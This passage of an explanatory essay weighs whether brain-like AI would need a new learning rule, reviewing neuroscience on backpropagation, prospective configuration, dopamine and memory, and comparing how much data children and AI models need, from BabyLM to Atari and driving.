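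Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder understanding. He imagines a device in Alice's brain that makes her say whatever Bob said in the same situation, and he expects her to understand less as a result. Greenblatt replied that the brain's algorithm doesn't have to benefit from imitation immediately, as long as developers can find some way to use the data.

The history of Go supports Greenblatt on this point. DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. A version that used no human games overtook it the following year. Imitation helped the new method become useful sooner, though it later proved unnecessary.

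Greenblatt also expects the first versions to use computing power inefficiently. They might need 1,000 times as much as a human lifetime of learning to match top experts, and he thinks researchers would take a while to close the gap. He uses Go to estimate how quickly a system could pass through the human range. He estimates that ten times the computation raised AlphaZero by two to four standard deviations, a measure of how widely players' skill is spread around the average. A skilled player is about two standard deviations above the average, and a strongly superhuman one about 7.5. He estimates that going from the first level to the second takes 30 to 300 times the computation. For AI that is matching top people, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations from each tenfold increase. If that rate held throughout, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times the computation.

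Byrnes has a possible answer. He expects brain-like AI to need about a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4. He also thinks that once researchers understand the cortex in outline, some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will help them fill in the details quickly. He expects the new paradigm to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in at most two years. LLMs improved over many years, but he attributes much of that long progression to their dependence on data and computing power, which he thinks brain-like AI would not share.

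Other technologies don't settle the matter. In a 2021 discussion with Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects sudden progress, pointed out that the Wright brothers had prototypes before their first plane, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. Their gliders were weaker versions of the plane in one sense, though they were useless for transport. So powered flight began suddenly, but the first flight lasted only 12 seconds, and it took years of gradual improvement to make planes useful.

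An early version of a new AI method might likewise beat LLMs at one narrow task long before it could replace them. LeCun's V-JEPA 2 may be an early example in robotics, though not of the undiscovered learning rule that Byrnes has in mind.

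## What neuroscience shows about how the brain learns

Nobody has observed the cortex's learning rule, though Byrnes, Cannell and Millidge all have views about it. Neuroscientists have found many ways a synapse can grow stronger or weaker, but they don't know how the brain determines which synapses to change so that the changes together improve performance. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation solves it for artificial networks, and neuroscientists have argued since the 1980s about whether the brain could use backpropagation too.

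### Why backpropagation looks implausible in a brain

In the earlier example of a chain with two weights, the correction to the first weight depended on the value of the second. A computer can look that value up, but a neuron can't, because a synapse carries signals in only one direction and an error can't travel back through it. The brain would need a second connection of the same strength running the other way, and it would have to keep the two equal as learning changed them. The cortex has many feedback connections, but nobody has shown that they match the forward ones in strength this closely.

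Timing is another difficulty. A computer runs the network forward, stores the activity of every unit, and then sends the errors backward while the stored activities stay fixed. But someone who trips on a step has to keep seeing and moving while learning from the mistake. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, which presents a model of how the cortex might learn, lists the separate forward and backward phases among the biological problems with backpropagation. In backpropagation, learning signals are also assumed not to affect the network's predictions, whereas in a living brain they strongly affect what neurons do.

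### Approximations that neurons could manage

A network can learn even if its feedback connections don't match its forward ones. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues trained networks that sent errors back through fixed, random connections. The networks learned because their forward weights gradually changed until the random feedback pushed them in roughly the right direction. The method did much worse in later tests on hard image-recognition tasks, so it probably doesn't fully explain how the brain learns.

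In 2020 Lillicrap, Hinton and colleagues proposed that the change feedback causes in a neuron's activity can serve as the error, so feedback connections wouldn't need to carry errors themselves. Suppose a neuron fires 10 times a second without feedback and 12 times with it. The increase of 2 means its active inputs should grow stronger, and a drop to 7 would mean they should weaken. Every synapse could then learn from information available at its own neuron.

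Other models separate the two kinds of signal in space. The large pyramidal neurons of the cortex receive most of their sensory input near the cell body and most of their feedback on distant branches, called dendrites. A neuron built like this could receive both at once, so the brain would not have to pause for a backward phase.

In the theory of predictive coding, each neuron is paired with another that measures the difference between the first neuron's activity and the activity the rest of the network predicts for it. The network adjusts its activity, and then its weights, to reduce the total of these differences. Such a network can closely reproduce the weight changes of backpropagation, but only when the feedback is extremely weak or very brief. So a brain could run something close to backpropagation, though this result is not evidence that it does.

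### Settling first and learning afterwards

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that these restrictions removed the most useful feature of predictive coding. Without the restrictions, the neurons first settle into a pattern of activity that fits the right answer, and the weights then change to make that pattern easier to produce again. Song and colleagues call this "prospective configuration".

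Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell. Both expectations depend on some of the same connections, so correcting one can damage the other.

A tiny network shows how this happens. The sight of the river has strength 1 and passes through weight w to a middle unit, which predicts the sound through weight a and the smell through weight b. All three weights start at 1, so the bear expects both the sound and the smell at strength 1. The correct values are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell.

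Backpropagation finds an error only at the sound and assigns it equally to a and w. With a step size of 0.2, both fall to 0.8 and b stays at 1. The expected sound drops to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but the expected smell also drops, to 0.8.

Prospective configuration instead holds the sound at 0 and the smell at 1, and lets the middle unit's activity h settle where the total error is smallest:

(h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)².

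The first term is the mismatch between the middle unit's activity, h, and what the sight of the river predicts, and the others are the mismatches at the sound and the smell. The total is lowest at h = 2/3. With the middle unit less active, the network would predict too little smell, which creates an error at the smell that doesn't arise in backpropagation. Each weight then changes by the step size, times the error at the unit it leads to, times the activity of the unit it comes from. With a step size of 0.5, w falls to 0.83 and a to 0.78, but b rises to 1.11, which makes up for most of the damage to the smell prediction.

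| | Expected sound | Expected smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After one step of backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After one step of prospective configuration | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The step sizes differ so that both methods correct the sound prediction by about the same amount. Backpropagation would also correct the smell prediction, but only after the bear had visited the river several more times.

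Song and colleagues compared prospective configuration with backpropagation in larger networks, choosing the best step size for each. In a 15-layer network that learned to classify pictures, errors fell faster with prospective configuration, though the advantage was smaller in shallower networks. Prospective configuration also did better when the network had to learn from one example at a time, as an animal does. Engineers usually average the corrections from a batch of examples, because backpropagation's individual corrections are erratic. In another test, a network alternated between two tasks, each to recognize five kinds of clothing. With prospective configuration, it forgot less of one task while it practised the other. The advantage was especially large when the researchers kept changing what some of the outputs meant, so the network had to revise part of its knowledge and keep the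 rest.

They also used the theory to explain odd human behaviour in an earlier experiment. People moved a stick towards a target while a disturbance pushed their movement one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. The experimenters then paired the red background with the disturbance previously used with blue. This changed how people moved the next time they saw blue, as if they had inferred from the disturbance that the blue situation applied. A small network with prospective configuration reproduced the effect. A matching network trained by backpropagation did not, because backpropagation doesn't change the connections leaving an inactive unit.

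The behavioural evidence is suggestive, but other theories, such as statistical models of how people infer hidden causes, had already explained the same results. The simulations are also much smaller than an LLM. The largest used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, so they don't show how much of the advantage would remain at a larger scale. The network has to settle again for every example, which is slow on a digital computer, although Song and colleagues cite later work that brings the speed close to backpropagation's.

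Byrnes could point to prospective configuration as a simple rule that most AI developers ignore and that beats backpropagation in conditions animals face. But it uses known mathematics and runs on ordinary computers. There is also no sharp line between it and backpropagation, because the same network makes the changes backpropagation would make if its weights change after the neurons have settled for only a few steps. A brain whose synapses changed continuously might begin with something like backpropagation and move towards prospective configuration within a single experience.

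### The algorithm that brains and machines share

Neuroscientists understand the brain's reward system much better than they understand the cortex. It appears to use temporal-difference learning, a method of reinforcement learning that Sutton developed in the 1980s. The method learns to predict future reward by comparing each prediction with the one that follows it. *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* gives the error as

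δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t).

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, V(t) is the future reward the learner expects at that time, and V(t+1) is what it expects a moment later. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes delayed rewards count for less. If δ is positive, the outcome was better than expected, and the learner raises V(t) by a fraction of δ.

Suppose a light comes on shortly before an animal gets juice worth 1, and γ is 0.9. At first the light has no value to the animal, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If the animal corrects half the error each time, the value of the light rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and approaches 1. The juice then produces no error, because the animal expects it. But the light still comes without warning, so it produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If the juice fails to arrive after the light, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

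Dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave in much this way. *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system* describes the classic experiments of Wolfram Schultz, in which these neurons normally fired four or five times a second. An unexpected reward made them fire faster. Once a cue reliably came before the reward, they responded to the cue instead, and if the reward didn't come, their firing dropped below its normal rate. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports a closer match in a task with several steps, where monkeys' dopamine responses rose and fell with the calculated error through the whole sequence.

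Learning from reward prediction errors is the best example of an algorithm that AI and the brain share, and researchers wrote it down before anyone recognized it in the brain. But Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe the theory as highly influential and controversial. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, point out that experiments contradict some of its predictions. They also object that the usual models assume the brain has a fixed set of timing signals for each stimulus, which would be impractical for all the stimuli an animal might meet. In their alternative model, the brain also learns its representation of time.

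Another challenge is to explain how fast animals learn. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports experiments in which the amount mice learned from each pairing of a cue and a reward was proportional to the time between rewards. A mouse that gets a reward every ten minutes would therefore learn ten times as much from each one as a mouse that gets a reward every minute, and both would learn the same amount in an hour. In the usual models, the mouse that experiences more pairings in that hour learns more. If the experimental result holds widely, brains learn unusually large amounts from rare events, and standard temporal-difference learning doesn't explain how.

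The dopamine evidence is compatible with Byrnes's view, because he places the missing algorithm in the cortex. Dopamine also leaves most of the credit assignment problem unsolved. In a March 2026 article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the neuroscientist Mark Harnett explains that chemicals like dopamine reach large groups of neurons at once, so every cell gets the same signal regardless of how much it contributed to the result. He calls this a workable but inefficient way to learn.

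### Fast and slow memory

The brain also divides its learning between a fast system and a slow one. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation and remember his childhood, but he formed almost no new memories of events. He still got better at skills such as tracing a star in a mirror, though he didn't remember having practised.

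In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus quickly records individual experiences and later replays them, so that the cortex can learn from them gradually, mixed with older material. They reasoned that a network that stores all its knowledge in shared weights has to change them slowly. If it learned in one go that a penguin is a bird that can't fly, it might damage what it knew about robins. Recordings from rats support the idea of replay, because cells in the hippocampus that fired together as the rats explored tend to fire together again during sleep.

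The cortex can sometimes learn quickly, however. In 2007 Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues trained rats for weeks to find different flavours of food at different places in an arena. The rats could then learn where two new flavours were in a single trial, and they still remembered the places after the researchers damaged their hippocampus two days later. New information that fitted what the rats already knew seems to have reached the cortex within those two days.

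An LLM's weights have no equivalent of the hippocampus. Fellous and colleagues note that people consolidate new memories in sleep with little harm to old ones. This supports the claim that the brain's architecture gives it an advantage, since two systems could together achieve what neither could alone, even if each used a familiar learning rule. Engineers can copy this arrangement, at least roughly. The DeepMind network that learned Atari games in 2015 stored its recent experiences and trained on random samples of them, partly to keep new experience from overwriting old.

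### Comparing LLMs with brains

A different kind of study compares what brains and LLMs have learned. Researchers record people's brain activity while they read or listen to a text, and give an LLM the same text. They then fit a set of weighted sums that converts the LLM's internal activity into the brain activity, or the reverse, and test it on words or sentences they left out of the fitting. If the conversion still works, the LLM and the brain must represent some of the same information.

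In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 22 models and to three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields many times a second, so they could also compare the order of events. Early layers of the LLMs best matched the brain's early response to a word, and deeper layers matched its later response. On average across nine of the models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.99. This correlation is over nine layers and doesn't measure how much of the listeners' brain activity the models accounted for.

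Models matched the brain's timing more closely when they were larger and received more text. In a family of models that differed only in size, the correlation rose from 0.44 with 14 million weights, which was too low to rule out chance, to 0.96 with 12 billion. In another model, it rose from 0.19 without any preceding words to 0.93 with 1,000, though most of the gain came in the first 50. Mamba, which is not a transformer, also matched the brain's order, but untrained models did not.

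But a model can predict brain activity for uninteresting reasons. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined three data sets that earlier studies had used. Many of those studies had divided their data at random, so neighboring moments could be split between the data used to fit the predictions and the data used to test them. Brain activity changes slowly, and they found that a formula that used only which moments were close together, and nothing about language, could beat an LLM. When they divided the data more carefully, the length and position of a sentence explained the scores of untrained models. On one widely used data set, those features and simple word meanings explained most of the score of GPT-2 XL, a trained LLM.

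*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) defends the comparisons with several checks on scans of six people reading 243 sentences. The scores remained when Parra compressed the scans from about 200,000 numbers to 50. They fell when he removed the models' information about word order, and disappeared when he replaced the language models with similar networks trained on proteins. So the scores don't come merely from using a large transformer. But a network trained on proteins has no information about what English words mean, so this control can't show that the scores reflect more than word meanings.

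The raw correlations are also lower than the scores. Parra's best model had a correlation of about 0.21, which became a score of 0.65 after he divided it by 0.32, his estimate of the highest correlation possible with such noisy scans.

Even a perfect match would not show that brains and LLMs learn by the same algorithm, because the comparison begins after both have learned the language and the LLM's weights have stopped changing. In Song and colleagues' work, a predictive coding network and an ordinary network with corresponding weights make identical predictions from the same input, although they learn differently, so a brain scan during reading could not tell them apart. Raugel and colleagues compare the similarity to that between the wings of bats and birds, which evolved separately.

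The comparisons provide some evidence that AI can learn at least some of what the cortex learns without using the cortex's learning rule, since training models on a large amount of text with backpropagation has produced representations that partly resemble a person's.

### Looking for the error signal

The best evidence would come from watching individual neurons and their synapses while an animal learns. This has been difficult mainly because nobody knows how much a given neuron contributes to an ordinary skill, or therefore what its error should be. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided this problem by creating a skill that depended on neurons they had chosen.

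Researchers picked eight or ten neurons in a mouse's cortex and split them at random into two groups. Activity in the first group turned a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the second turned it away. If the mouse reached the target within 28 seconds, it got sugar water. All six mice learned to do this. Because the researchers had set the rules, they knew that a useful error signal should affect the two groups in opposite ways. Dopamine is thought to provide a single signal broadcast to every neuron, which would affect both groups alike.

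They compared each neuron's signals near its cell body with those in its distant dendrites. When the pattern was moving towards the target, signals in the dendrites were relatively strong in the first group and relatively weak in the second. When it was moving away, this reversed. The mice failed to learn properly when the researchers used light to activate cells that inhibit the dendrites. The inhibition also made the neurons active less often, so it may have disrupted more than the error signal, although the researchers recalibrated the task to allow for the change.

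Harnett, who led the research, calls it the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from signals specific to each neuron. The finding weakens the old objection that living tissue could not deliver such precise feedback. But the signals were faint: just before a trial ended, a computer could use them to tell successes from failures 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Unlike the signals in standard backpropagation, they reflected whether the error was growing or shrinking, not how large it was. Francioni and colleagues think their results might fit target propagation, which gives each neuron a target activity instead of an error. Song's group relates this method closely to prospective configuration.

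The signals may have guided the neurons' activity from moment to moment without changing any synapses. The researchers also don't know whether each area of the cortex calculates its own errors or receives them from the next area, as backpropagation would require.

In 2025 William Wright, Takaki Komiyama and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tracked individual synapses in mice learning a movement. They found that synapses on different parts of the same neuron followed different rules. Some grew stronger when they were active at the same time as neighbouring synapses, and others when their activity coincided with the firing of the whole neuron. So the cortex may not have a single learning rule like the one backpropagation provides for an LLM.

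An experiment that combined the two methods could test the main theories against each other. Researchers would know each neuron's contribution to the task and could measure how its synapses changed after a mistake. If prospective configuration is right, the neurons should shift towards the improved activity pattern as soon as the mouse sees the result, before the synapses change. If the brain uses something closer to standard backpropagation, most of that shift should appear only after the synapses change. Such a test looks feasible in one small patch of a mouse's cortex, but tracking an error synapse by synapse through several areas is much further off.

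## How much data people and models need

Neuroscientists may be a long way from observing the brain's learning rule directly, but it is easier to measure how much data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level. The less it needs, the better its sample efficiency. People seem far more sample-efficient than AI models, and many researchers take this as the main sign that the brain has a better learning algorithm. The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as data.

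### Counting words

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a child in a talkative home hears about a million words a month, while a child who hears little speech gets about a tenth of that. Reading two or three books a week adds roughly ten million words a year, so a bookish 20-year-old may have taken in 400 million words.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 25 trillion words.

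| Person | Words heard or read | Words in V4-Pro's training for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 4 million |
| Five-year-old in a talkative home | 60 million | 400,000 |
| Thirteen-year-old in a talkative home | 160 million | 160,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 60,000 |

The figure for the thirteen-year-old extends Frank's rate of a million words a month and leaves out reading. Frank estimated the gap at between a thousandfold and a hundred-thousandfold. It is wider now because DeepSeek used more than 20 times as much text as the developers of Chinchilla, one of the models he considered. According to *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. Someone who heard a million words a month would need about two million years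 to hear V4-Pro's training text.

These ratios compare how much data each learner received, which may be much more than it needed. V4-Pro's developers wanted it to write software and answer questions about almost any subject, which no five-year-old can do, so the ratios don't show that a model needs 25 trillion words to learn to speak English.

### Counting what a child sees

LeCun thinks a word count leaves out most of what children learn from. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds, and that the optic nerves have about two million fibres, each of which carries about one byte a second. The total is

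5.8 × 10⁷ seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

At three bytes per token, V4-Pro's training text comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, so by this count the child and the model receive about the same amount of data. In an earlier version of the calculation, LeCun assumed ten bytes a second for each fibre, which would give the child more than ten times as much data as the model.

But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child sees nearly the same thing from one moment to the next, whereas most sentences contain something new. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that people take in about a billion bits a second through their senses, but think and act at only about ten. At ten bits a second, a four-year-old has processed about 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of V4-Pro's text. The gap could therefore be anything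 from zero to a millionfold, depending on which bits matter.

Blind children provide better evidence, because they receive almost none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation yet learn to talk, usually with modest delays at most. So vision can't explain how children learn a language from so few words, though it may explain much of what they know about objects. More video hasn't been enough for AI so far, either. V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, and is still much less capable than a toddler.

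### Models on a child's ration of words

Researchers can test how much text a model needs by restricting its training data. BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a smaller track. Its organizers chose limits inspired by human development, and they also wanted university groups to be able to afford to compete. In the 2025 round, the text they supplied for the larger track included 29 million words of conversation with children, 26 million from children's books, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia. Entrants could also assemble their own datasets.

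The usual test of grammar is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, as in "The keys to the shed are missing" and "The keys to the shed is missing". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and individual people score close to 90.

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed the main studies in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. They found that the best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81 per cent on the grammar test BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a version of Meta's Llama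 with 70 billion weights. So a model can learn most ordinary grammar from about as many words as a teenager has encountered, and the trillions of other words developers use must mainly serve other purposes.

But the models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear and still master. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", not the first. GPT-2 barely beat chance on such questions after training on 10 million words, and training on 50 million didn't help. By the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process syntax much as adults do. Bazin and colleagues point out that a model may go through its text ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. The organizers have answered that people can revisit their memories. Replay in the hippocampus gives this some support, although nobody knows how often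 a child's brain replays a sentence.

The gap between models and children is much larger for flexible learning, such as learning from instructions, than for grammar. The organizers of the 2025 round wanted to test the models by giving them examples in their input, but found that models with so little training could not reliably learn this way. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits for such in-context learning appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A child who has heard a few million words can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

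Fifteen groups or individuals submitted 32 models to the competition in 2025, but no entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, on the combined language tests. The best scored 58.4, against 63.0 for GPT-BERT. Many entrants arranged their training text from easy to hard, as parents and schools do, but the most effective changes were to the architecture or the training objective.

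The fourth round, in 2026, added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, and allowed entrants in the other tracks to use captioned pictures and feedback from a larger model. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives 80.75 per cent as the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard in early May. This is lower than GPT-BERT's 86 per cent in 2024, perhaps partly because the organizers have since limited how many times a model can train on the same text. On a test of basic world knowledge where guessing scores 50, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the highest score in the 100-million-word track, 59.5, which is still poor for a learner with as much experience of language as a teenager.

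In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) describe their entry, which led the multilingual track when they submitted it, scoring 11 points above their baseline. They used a larger model that read individual characters, and they had an LLM summarize and translate the English text. This shows that better text can make up for having less of it. But the LLM had already read far more than any child, so the result doesn't show how a person manages without such help.

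### A camera on one child's head

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University tested how much a network could learn from what one child saw and heard. An Australian boy called Sam wore a head camera for a short time each week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. In 2024, the researchers reported training a network on 61 hours of these recordings, about 1 per cent of Sam's waking life. They paired some 600,000 video frames with 37,500 things people said around him.

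The network turned each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training made the lists for a frame and an utterance more alike if the two had occurred together, and less alike if they had not. If Sam often saw a ball when someone said "ball", the list for the word would end up similar to the lists for pictures of balls. Nobody specified which object a word meant, and the network had no built-in knowledge of objects.

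In the test, the network heard a word and chose among four frames from Sam's videos. It was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, scored 67 per cent. But on pictures of isolated objects that were not from Sam's videos, the network scored only about 35 per cent, while CLIP was nearly perfect.

The network's success is good evidence that a general learner can pick up some nouns from a small part of a child's experience. It is much weaker evidence about language as a whole, because the main test covered 22 words, and a two-year-old also understands sentences and asks for things. The recordings also show only what Sam looked at. The network benefited from his choices without making any itself, so its success doesn't show that a passive learner would do as well with footage from a fixed camera.

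### Two hours of Atari

Video games once showed a much clearer human advantage. DQN, DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing network, was trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 924 hours of play. The professional tester it was compared with had about two hours of practice. DQN scored at least three-quarters as much as the tester on more than half of the 49 games, but less than a tenth as much on Frostbite.

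In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which achieved a median score of 109 per cent of the tester's across 26 games after playing each for two hours. Like DQN, it recorded its experience for reuse, but it also learned a model that predicted the results of its moves, and used the model to try out moves before making them. Researchers had closed a gap of nearly 500-fold in six years while still training the network by backpropagation.

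EfficientZero's result is one of the best reasons not to treat a large difference in data as proof of an undiscovered learning rule. But despite its median score, it did very badly on some games. On Frostbite it scored about 300 points, while the human tester scored more than 4,000. It also used its two hours of play much more intensively than a person could, by training on the same recorded moments again and again.

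But EfficientZero lacked the knowledge that people bring to a new game. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, measured how much such knowledge helps by redrawing a simple game so that familiar objects became meaningless patches of texture. People took much longer to finish the redrawn game, but the change made little difference to a reinforcement learning program. So part of the human advantage comes from earlier knowledge, though an experiment with adults can't show whether that knowledge is innate or learned.

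### Learning to drive

People often use driving to make the same point. Many American states require about 50 hours of supervised practice, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. By September 2025, the self-driving company Waymo had driven 127 million miles with no one at the wheel, which is about 85,000 times as far. It had also driven billions of miles in simulation.

But most of those 127 million miles came after the cars could already drive. A company also needs many miles to prove its cars are safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers, whose rate was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Teenagers can drive without such proof, though their rate of fatal crashes per mile is about three times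 that of adults over 20.

A teenager starting driving lessons has already spent 16 years learning to see, judge speed and guess what other people will do. The lessons add a small skill to that knowledge. The teenager should therefore be compared with an AI system that first learns about roads and people from other sources and then gets 50 hours of driving practice.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, doesn't think prior knowledge fully explains why people need less data than models. He told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career, and he thinks today's models resemble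 the first.

He accepts that evolution may have prepared people for vision and movement, and so for much of driving. But people also learn mathematics and programming from little practice, and these skills are too recent for evolution to have shaped the brain for them. He takes this as a sign that people have better machine learning. Byrnes reasons the same way about rocket engineering, but mathematics and programming make a better comparison because an LLM has usually read far more about them than any student before it begins to practise. If it still needs more practice problems than a student does, a lack of background reading can't be the reason.

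Sutskever offered no measurements and said he could not discuss his ideas about the cause. There is also some contrary evidence. Yiping Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem, repeated many times, raised a small model's score on a standard test from 36 to 73.6 per cent, as much as training on about 1,200 problems did. The model can't have learned much mathematics from one problem, so the training probably brought out methods it had already learned from text. The result still suggests that developers may use many more practice problems than some gains require.

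### Trying to use less

For most of the history of LLMs, developers had little reason to use less text. Text from the internet was almost free, while computing power was expensive, so the cheapest way to improve a model was usually to train it on new text rather than repeat old text. Frank observed in 2023 that sample efficiency had not been a priority for the field.

Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford University asked in 2025 what developers should do if they had a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. Larger models and more passes over 200 million tokens helped at first, but then the models began to memorize the text and did worse on new passages. The researchers prevented this with weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero so that they stay large only if that helps the model fit the data. The best setting was about 30 times as strong as usual. They then trained several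 models separately and averaged their predictions.

They extended the trends to ever larger and more numerous models and estimated that the combined method could match the standard one with 5.17 times less data. Running many models and averaging them would take a lot of computation, but they could train one model an eighth of the group's size to imitate it and keep 83 per cent of the benefit from averaging. When they gave an existing model further training on mathematical text, similar methods needed 17.5 times less data than ordinary further training.

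In early 2026, the research company Q Labs started an open contest called NanoGPT Slowrun, which gives everyone the same 100 million tokens and sets no limit on computation. Within weeks, Q Labs reported that a group of large models had reached the loss that a standard model reaches after about a billion tokens, or ten times as much data. In January, another company, Flapping Airplanes, announced $180 million in funding to look for ways to train models on far less data. It had published no measured gains when it launched.

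A tenfold saving from a few weeks' work suggests that the standard training methods waste data. But the thirteen-year-old's advantage over V4-Pro is about 160,000-fold, so matching it would take about five successive tenfold savings. The required saving may be smaller, since a model that only had to match a thirteen-year-old wouldn't need all of V4-Pro's knowledge. The data-saving methods also use more computation, so they would not make a model cheaper to train.

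### Why people need less

The lack of incentive therefore partly explains the gap, and probably accounts for at least the tenfold saving in data that researchers found soon after they began looking. It is much less convincing as an explanation of the whole gap. BabyLM's entrants have been trying to train models on less data since 2023, and most of their models still can't learn from a few examples. Robot developers have always had to pay for their data, yet robots also need far more practice than children.

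Children might instead learn from better data. They combine several senses, choose what to look at and can ask questions. In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel. One kitten walked and the other rode in a basket, so both saw much the same things, but only the one that walked learned to guide its movements properly by sight. This supports the idea that an animal learns more when it controls its own experience.

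The evidence from language is less favourable. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training models on speech to children instead of Wikipedia. They also cite a study of the Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian Amazon, whose children learn to talk although adults seldom speak to them directly. In BabyLM's 2025 round, feedback from a larger model was less effective than ordinary text, and Charpentier and colleagues found that models that also learned from pictures remained hard to train. These results may mean that rich experience doesn't matter much, or that it matters only to a learner that can use it, in which case AI lacks a better algorithm as well as better data.

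A third possibility is that evolution did most of the training in advance. Frank mentions innate knowledge of objects and people, or patterns of wiring that lead a child to acquire such knowledge quickly. As Zador argues, comparing a child with an untrained network ignores this inheritance. But the genome is too small to hold anything like the results of an LLM's training. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights would take up 1,600 gigabytes at one byte each, about 2,000 times the size of the genome. Evolution could pass on a good arrangement of parts, some rewards and a way of learning, but very few facts, so its role was closer to that of the researchers who design an LLM than to that of the text that trains it.

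R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths tested how much a head start of this kind helps. They trained a network on many small artificial languages so its starting weights favoured certain kinds of pattern. It could then learn a new artificial language from a few examples, which an ordinary network could not do. When it learned English from about eight million words of speech to children, it did only slightly better than an ordinary network. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026), an entry in the 2026 BabyLM round, uses a similar idea and describes models that learn from structured material such as piano music before they are trained on any language. A good head start seems to matter most when data are extremely scarce, and by the age of five a child has heard too many words for it to explain the whole difference between people and models in learning language.

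The case that people have a better learning algorithm rests largely on the part of the gap that these explanations don't account for. It is strongest for recent skills such as programming, where evolution gave people no specific help and models have already read more than people have. Atari games provide the weakest support, because engineers closed most of the gap there with better methods built on an old learning rule. The evidence supports the claim that people learn more from each example than current AI does. It gives less support to Byrnes's stronger claim that this requires a kind of learning LLM developers don't have, because nobody has yet found out how far their existing methods can go when data are the only limit.

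### Experiments that could decide it

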